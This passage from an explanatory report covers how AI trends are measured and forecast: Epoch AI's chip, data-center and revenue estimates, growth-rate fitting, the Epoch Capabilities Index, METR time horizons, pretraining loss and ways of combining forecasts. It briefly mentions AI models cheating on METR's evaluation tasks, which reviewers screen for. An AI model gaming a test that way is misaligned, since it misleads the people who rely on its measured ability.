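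Epoch AI's model can be checked against totals from Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count was about 15% too low. The most likely causes are slightly overestimated chip prices or revenue assigned to the wrong generation. Epoch AI did not fully resolve the difference, because it considered the results close enough and wanted a model that works for all Nvidia's chips.

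Counting Google's chips takes more steps. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company, so Epoch's staff start with Broadcom's AI revenue and subtract networking equipment and other customers' orders. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for 2024. To get a price per chip, they estimate what each one costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin. They estimate about $12,000 for the latest generation in the data, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

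Epoch AI's largest known error was in its count of Amazon's chips. In early January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly by studying the data centers that use them. A month later, Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted the new figure and left the old one in its documentation "for transparency". For Huawei, it combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree widely. Its total for 2025 is about 800,000 chips, compared with the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, which may count only chips made entirely in China.

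### Data centers

A modern AI data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page on data centers explains how staff use these images to count chips. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which gives the power of the computers inside. They then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 with that share included, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment would run about 69,000 of them.

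Permits provide a second source. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application may list the generators' capacity and the number of buildings planned. At a Google site in Omaha, staff counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and staff settled on 147.

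Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power consumption to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to estimate because they have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. An outsider would therefore find it hard to repeat that step.

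Many data centers are missing from the database. When 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project, it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Adding up the sites in the database would greatly exaggerate growth over that year, because much of the increase came from finding more sites.

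The chip and data center series also depend on each other. Staff often infer which chips a site contains from their data on who owns which chips, and they calculate the coverage figure from chip sales. The first Trainium2 chip estimate instead relied on data about data centers. Agreement between the two series is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Company revenue

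The revenue data involves less modeling. *AI Companies Documentation* (Josh You, John Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a table in which each row is one report of a company's revenue, with its date and source. A specific figure from the company is labeled "Confident", a credible news report based on insiders is labeled "Likely", and anything weaker is labeled "Uncertain". Unlike the labels for models, these have no numerical range.

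Many of the reports give annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $1 billion in December has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in only $7 billion that year. A forecasting question has to specify which of the two figures will be used.

Epoch AI warns that individual data points are not completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims and their accounting practices differ. It has no formal rule for choosing companies, but it prioritizes those with the most capable models or the largest businesses. It left out Alibaba for lack of data.

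### Fitting a growth rate

A quantity that grows by the same factor each year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To find the growth rate, an analyst takes the logarithm of each value and fits a straight line to the results. Suppose the line for training compute rises from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. The logarithm rises from 24 to about 25.4, or 0.7 a year, and 10^0.7 is about 5, so compute is growing about fivefold a year.

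Trend trackers often give a doubling time instead. The conversion is

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

A quantity that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, each year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly growth factor), so sixfold growth a year means doubling every 4.6 months.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
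| Training compute of notable models since 2010 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Total AI chip capacity since 2022, as of January 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which data points are included in the fit, especially when there are few. In an early analysis, Epoch AI found four reports of Anthropic's annualized revenue, rising from $100 million in October 2023 to $875 million in January 2025 and $1.4 billion that March. Revenue grew about 5.5-fold a year between October 2023 and January 2025. From January to March 2025, the annual rate was about sixteenfold, but a long-range forecast using that rate would have relied on only two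 news reports.

Epoch AI uses bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in its training compute trends. Many times over, it draws models at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and refits the line to see how much the slope varies. It also varies how many of the top models it includes. For frontier language models, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. Over four years, growth at the low end of that range would multiply compute by 256, and growth at the high end by about 1,300.

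Measured growth rates also change when growth itself speeds up or slows down. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published on Epoch AI's site in October 2026, splits the chip series at the start of 2024. The computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. In January, Epoch AI had reported that the total capacity of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure measures total capacity rather than quarterly sales, but the starting date alone can produce a gap of this size. A quantity that grows sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two grows by an average of 3.3-fold a year. Three more years at that average rate would multiply the quantity by about 36, compared with about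 16 at the recent rate.

Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant. It may reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin. If so, the growth rate could rise again once Rubin sales enter the data.

Measured growth also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in number in the third quarter of 2026 but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than a chip's peak speed, grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Someone who used computing power, the more familiar series, to forecast how many agents companies could run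 would have been far too low.

### Secrecy and revisions

The most serious weakness of the model database is that its gaps are systematic. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models had no compute figure in December 2026, and many of those were the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates were all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None was for an Anthropic model, even though Epoch AI estimates that between July and September 2026 alone, the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. Much of that money pays for serving customers, but the amount still suggests that Anthropic's absence is more likely due to missing estimates than to small training runs.

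If secrecy had always hidden the same fraction of compute, it would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, because it would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. Growing secrecy makes the estimate too low. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year for four years, but by the end the largest run known to outsiders is only a third the size of the true largest. Comparing the known runs at the start and end would give growth of 3.8-fold a year. Bootstrapping can't reveal this error, because it only resamples models already in the data.

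The way Epoch AI selects notable models could bias the trend in either direction. The cost test favors large training runs, while the benchmark test also admits small models that do well at a specialized task. A trend fitted to all notable models therefore measures something different from one fitted to the largest language models. Epoch AI describes the list as non-exhaustive and doesn't present it as a representative sample.

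Revisions affect some forecasts more than others. The correction to Amazon's chip count removed 1.1 million Trainium2s, equivalent to about 730,000 H100s. That was less than 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that all six designers had sold, so a forecast of the world total would hardly have changed. But a forecast of Amazon's own chips based on the January figure would have started too high by a factor of 1.8.

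Epoch AI has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with companies it measures, which gives outsiders some reason to check its work. Besides receiving grants from Coefficient Giving, it sells custom research and advice, and its home page advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. But Epoch AI publishes its data for free, along with the code for its Nvidia, AMD and Google chip estimates, so critics can change an assumption and see how the estimates change.

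Traders on Manifold bet on Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By December, the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 6% below 10^27, a natural threshold for a question. Even a "Confident" estimate can be off by a factor of three, so a small change in assumed utilization could raise the estimate past 10^27 and settle such a question without any company training a larger model.

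## Measuring AI capability over time and extending the trend

Training compute is measured in operations and revenue in dollars, but capability has no natural unit. A forecaster who wants to extend a capability trend first needs a scale that covers models from different years. Such a scale is usually built from benchmark scores.

### The benchmarks and how they wear out

Five benchmarks appear especially often in AI forecasts.

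| Benchmark | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard, original mathematics problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems reported in open-source software, so that the project's tests pass |
| OSWorld | Carry out everyday tasks in desktop programs, using the screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Cybench | Solve exercises from hacking competitions by finding and exploiting a weakness |
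| RE-Bench | Do open-ended machine learning research tasks, such as speeding up a program, for comparison with human experts |

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores that Epoch AI collected on three mathematics benchmarks show how quickly this happens. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% on a practice version of the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students. GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later, in August 2025, scored 91% on the practice AIME and 27% on the third benchmark, FrontierMath.

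Benchmarks are just as uninformative when scores are near zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0% on FrontierMath, but they scored 4% and 32% on the competition problems.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a five-year forecast for a single benchmark is often just "close to the maximum". That maximum can be below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. A high score may also mean less than it seems to. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

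### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. The expected score is

score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

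The same equation can be written in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of tasks a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a_b × (C_m − D_b).

So as capability rises, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise in a straight line.

The method can compare two benchmarks even when no model has been tested on both. In Epoch AI's three-benchmark data, no model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. But GPT-4 and a few others have scores on GSM8K and the competition problems, and GPT-5 and many others have scores on the competition problems and FrontierMath. The method uses the first group to estimate how much harder the competition problems are than GSM8K, and the second to estimate how much harder FrontierMath is than the competition problems. The first estimate is weak because the models in that group scored only 1% to 7% on the competition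 problems, a range where a large difference in capability barely changes the score.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore chose two values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. An ECI of 140 is meaningful only relative to other ECI values, but a gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

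### A case with two models and two benchmarks

These two models' actual scores are enough for a small version of the index.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (C = 130) | GPT-5 (C = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 7% (log-odds −2.59) | 87% (log-odds 1.90) |
| FrontierMath | 1% (log-odds −4.60) | 25% (log-odds −1.10) |

On the competition problems, the log-odds rise by 4.49 over 20 points of capability, so the slope is 4.49 ÷ 20 = 0.2245. The difficulty is the capability at which the log-odds reach zero, which is 130 + 2.59 ÷ 0.2245 = 141.5. For FrontierMath, the slope is 3.50 ÷ 20 = 0.175 and the difficulty is 150 + 1.10 ÷ 0.175 = 156.3. FrontierMath is therefore about 15 points harder.

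A third model, GPT-5 mini, scored 78% on the competition problems (log-odds 1.27). This implies a capability of 141.5 + 1.27 ÷ 0.2245 = 147.2 and an expected FrontierMath score of σ(0.175 × (147.2 − 156.3)), or about 17%. Its actual score was 19%. The same calculation is less accurate for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 84% on the competition problems. Its expected FrontierMath score was about 22%, but it scored 12%.

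Using many benchmarks reduces such errors. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing values that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an ECI. With the fuller data, Epoch AI put GPT-5 mini at 142, five points lower than in the small version.

### What changes in the index, and what it leaves out

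Epoch AI used to give separate scores to different settings of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an ECI of 142.5 when it could reason at length before answering and 138.1 when it couldn't. Aigazine, a news site, reports that in 2026 Epoch AI switched to each model's strongest result across all its settings. Having one score per model makes it easier to write a question about the index, but the change may favor models tested in many settings, since they have more chances to do well.

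Epoch AI was using 39 benchmarks in 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July 2026. If Epoch AI hasn't dropped any, the set now has at least 46.

Epoch AI refits the whole Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in one version of the data and 147 in the version in Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier trend. That difference of about three points equals two to three months of progress at recent rates. A forecasting question about when a model will reach a certain ECI should therefore specify which version counts.

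The index also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that this works fairly well, but that Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises their ECI scores without improving their performance as much on other tasks.

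### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in a unit people already understand, the time a human needs for a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

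Next, METR fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = σ(k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time and k is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are 1.39. If k is 0.6, that is 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two.

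An AI's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a whole, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

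The human times are less certain than they appear from the fitted curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for people who failed a task and tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with training compute, an error that is proportionally the same throughout does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that varies with task length, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

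Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

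### How far METR's tasks reach

A time horizon suite can saturate too. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Even the expanded suite had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

When METR added the Mythos preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days from 16 hours, they would have reached about 46 hours by late November. That is longer than a working week, so timing several people on each of many tasks that long would be slow and expensive.

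Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the scale, but the times people need to complete them are estimates, so forecasters should treat a late-2026 horizon of several days as much less certain than a horizon of one hour.

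Horizons may be far shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while researchers' own projects depend on context and are harder to judge. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its series can still be useful for predicting its next figure, but the gap is a strong reason not to read that figure as a forecast about jobs.

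### Choosing a scale

Forecasters turn a data series into a forecast in five steps: they choose a scale, choose a window of past data, fit a line, add uncertainty, and test the method on years they left out of the fit. The scale matters because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

If the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months, its log-odds rise from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71. The same gain takes a score from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Progress measured in percentage points therefore looks slow, then fast, then slow again, even if capability rises steadily.

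Three forecasters could extend this series in three ways.

| Assumption for each six months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| The score gains 2 percentage points | 10% | 14% |
| The log-odds gain 0.71 | 26% | 60% |
| The score doubles | 32% | 128% |

The doubling forecast looks sensible for two years and then predicts impossible scores. The percentage-point forecast stays too low because it starts on the flat part of the curve. Log-odds are usually the best choice for a benchmark score, although a forecast that starts at 2% depends on a handful of solved problems. If the true starting score was 3%, the gain in log-odds was only 0.30.

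A logarithmic scale is the natural choice for time horizons, as it is for training compute. METR found that steady doubling fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a line that rises by the same number of minutes each year or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown in growth. Without a slowdown to fit, small changes in the data can greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

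The ECI is meant to be used without taking its logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a linear rise in the ECI over time meant that the time horizon was doubling at regular intervals.

### Choosing a window

Fitting a line to all the available data works well if the growth rate has been constant, but the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has changed. Epoch AI found that the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that frontier scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

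The difference is large even over a single year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the slower rate gives 156 a year later and the faster rate gives 164. In the two-benchmark version of the index, those scores correspond to 49% and 79% on FrontierMath.

A shorter window shows a change sooner, but noise can also look like a change. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two connected lines and estimating from the data where they met. The slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the slope before it, just under the threshold of 2 they had set. When they tried the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. So the ECI series on its own is only moderate evidence of an acceleration.

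According to Epoch AI, growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by about 40% from October. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the two measures cover many of the same models and developers were concentrating on coding and mathematics, which raise scores on both. Some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may also come from the choice of scale. In METR's data, the horizon rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o in 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so models were crossing the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI.

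In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared several possible trend shapes on data it had kept out of the fit. Three of four measures showed an acceleration. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems and gives them five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. This may be because developers had not been training models for that kind of work. If so, the acceleration was real but limited to some skills, and it may not apply to the skill a forecaster is asked about.

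### One acceleration or two

A second change appeared in Anthropic's models. METR estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

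In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this reading, reasoning training produced a one-time increase in the rate of progress at each company, but at different times. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and it looked industry-wide because OpenAI's models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two.

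The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is speeding up AI research, the growth rate could increase again as models improve. If Anthropic got a delayed version of OpenAI's one-time increase, a straight line through its recent models is a better guide, and another doubling of the rate is unlikely without a new cause. The scores so far fit both explanations. A series of record scores follows whichever company is ahead, so its slope can change when the lead changes hands. Plotting each company separately is an easy way to check for this.

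### From a line to a date and a probability

A forecaster at the end of January 2026 might want to know when a model will reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, had the longest horizon in METR's new data, at 320 minutes. Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, three times as long, so the horizon has to double about 1.58 times (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). METR's data give three doubling times, depending on the period covered.

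| Window | Doubling time | Time from Opus 4.5 to 16 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 311 days | October 1, 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 207 days | June 19, 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 140 days | April 13, 2026 |

These dates start from the latest model to keep the arithmetic short. Starting from the fitted line is usually safer, because measurement error may have inflated a record-setting model's result.

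For the window since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the projected date between mid-May and early August. The starting value adds more uncertainty. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the date anywhere from mid-January to mid-October even with the doubling time fixed at 131 days. Over five or ten years, the growth rate would be the larger source of uncertainty, because only its error compounds.

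Forecasters on a platform give a probability that something will happen by a deadline, such as September 30, 2026. If both errors are independent and roughly normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the trend since 2023 gives about a 91% chance of reaching 16 hours by then, and the trend since 2019 gives about 50%. A forecaster who found the two windows equally convincing would average the two probabilities and say about 70%. The choice of window changes the probability by about 40 percentage points, and a confidence interval from a single fit does not include that uncertainty.

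If the question resolves on METR's published figure, the probability should be a little lower, because METR normally needs at least a week or two to test a new model and doesn't test every model. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, published with the Mythos result on May 8, suggests that Mythos came near or passed that level. This result favors the shortest window, but it is only one outcome.

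### Testing on years the fit has not seen

To test a method, a forecaster can hide the last year or two of data, fit the trend to the rest and compare the prediction with what happened. Ho and colleagues did this with a cutoff at the start of September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They deliberately picked an unfavorable date, just before reasoning models appeared. Testing with many cutoffs is better, because a single one might happen to suit the method.

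The hidden data should also be the figures available at the time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, METR measured its time horizon at 56 minutes, and the published doubling time was about seven months. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected about 100 minutes by the release of GPT-5 that August. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes, but later raised it to 214 using a new task suite, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only to 60. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.4 if scored before the revision, or about 2 if scored after it. The revision alone also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

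If forecasters test enough combinations of scale and window to find the best one, some combination will match the hidden years by luck. They can guard against this by choosing two or three methods beforehand, or by holding back a final stretch of data to use only once.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A method can pass all these tests and still fail when the underlying process changes. The clearest recent example comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" because perplexity is e raised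 to the power of the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the company's record of this measure and proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

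A trend fitted in November 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.022 over the next year. The two-line fit implies a fall of about 0.12, from three months at the old rate and nine at the new one. A fall that large would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Doubling the slope to be safe would still have predicted only a little over a third of it. Tests on earlier years would not have given much warning, because little changed in those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being separated by almost three years.

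Information from outside the series might have helped. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied its accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president had described the first of the new models, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Someone who knew about this backlog in 2025 could have assigned some probability to a sudden drop, though perhaps could not have predicted its size or date.

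Extending the new line gives a further fall of about 0.16 in the coming year. But if the drop was mostly a backlog, the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, may be a better guide to the long run. The old rate gives 0.02. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to show which rate is right, so a sensible forecast has to cover most of the range from 0.02 to 0.16.

The measurement is also in doubt because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published losses may not be corrected for this. OpenAI also says the test data was small. Neither problem seems likely to explain a change this large that began in 2026, well after the tokenization switch, but both make the exact ratio of seven less certain.

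Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and listed this among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. A forecaster watching only pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

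In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the ECI and METR's capability index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which METR researchers published as a hypothesis in an informal research note on December 5. The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens before they answer, so better next-token prediction need not bring an equal gain on tasks that allow long reasoning. Anyone who had multiplied the ECI's growth rate by seven in response to the loss data would have predicted gains of nearly 100 points a year.

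## Collecting and combining forecasts from people, markets and AI systems

A platform may receive hundreds of probabilities for the same question, but it has to publish a single figure. Its method of combining them can change that figure by ten percentage points even if the individual forecasts stay the same.

### Five forecasts, three results

Suppose five people forecast whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score by June, and answer 30%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The median is 70%, but the mean is 66% because the lowest forecast pulls it down.

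An extremized mean pushes the average away from 50%. The usual method is to convert each probability to log-odds, average them, multiply the average by a factor greater than one and convert the result back to a probability. The log-odds here are −0.85, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 0.80, which converts to a probability of 69%. Multiplying the average by 1.5 gives 1.20, or 77%.

Analysts extremize because forecasters often know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts would still give 70%. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right. The best extremizing factor therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and analysts have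 to estimate that factor from the same crowd's earlier questions.

The table compares the methods by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Combined forecast if the lowest answer were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 70% |
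| Mean | 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Extremized mean, factor 1.5 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 52% |

Extremizing improves the score a little when the crowd is on the right side of 50% and worsens it by more when it isn't. In this example, it beats the median only if events like this happen more than about 73% of the time. The median is the safest against cranks and typing errors, since it doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest forecast is. For the same reason, it gives no extra weight to someone who says 1% because they know the benchmark is about to be withdrawn.

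### Metaculus' two combined forecasts

For a yes/no question, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction is the weighted median of these forecasts. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 have about half of the total weight, so a small group reacting to news can move the median before the others return to the site.

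With few forecasters, the order in which they answer strongly affects the Community Prediction. It would be 80% if the five people above had answered from lowest to highest, and 60% if they had answered from highest to lowest.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not the time between them, so the newest forecasts on a quiet question can be months old. Metaculus now reduces this problem by withdrawing a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it or changes the setting. On a ten-year question, a forecast still stands for a year. Metaculus also hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones.

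The Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus retired in November 2024, gave more weight to people with better records and then extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a somewhat larger gap across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and noted that the difference could be greater for some categories, including AI. In these comparisons, weighting and extremizing reduced the score by only 1% to 4%.

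Combining only the best forecasters' predictions does not clearly work better than combining everyone's. A Metaculus employee tested this in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, using up to 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The five people with the best records did worse as a group than all the other forecasters combined. Groups of the top 20 or more beat the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but they never clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the lowest-ranked people made the crowd's combined forecast slightly worse. The comparison may be unfair to small groups, because a large crowd keeps producing fresh forecasts while five people may not return for weeks. It is also weak evidence about teams hired to work on a question together.

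### What a market price averages

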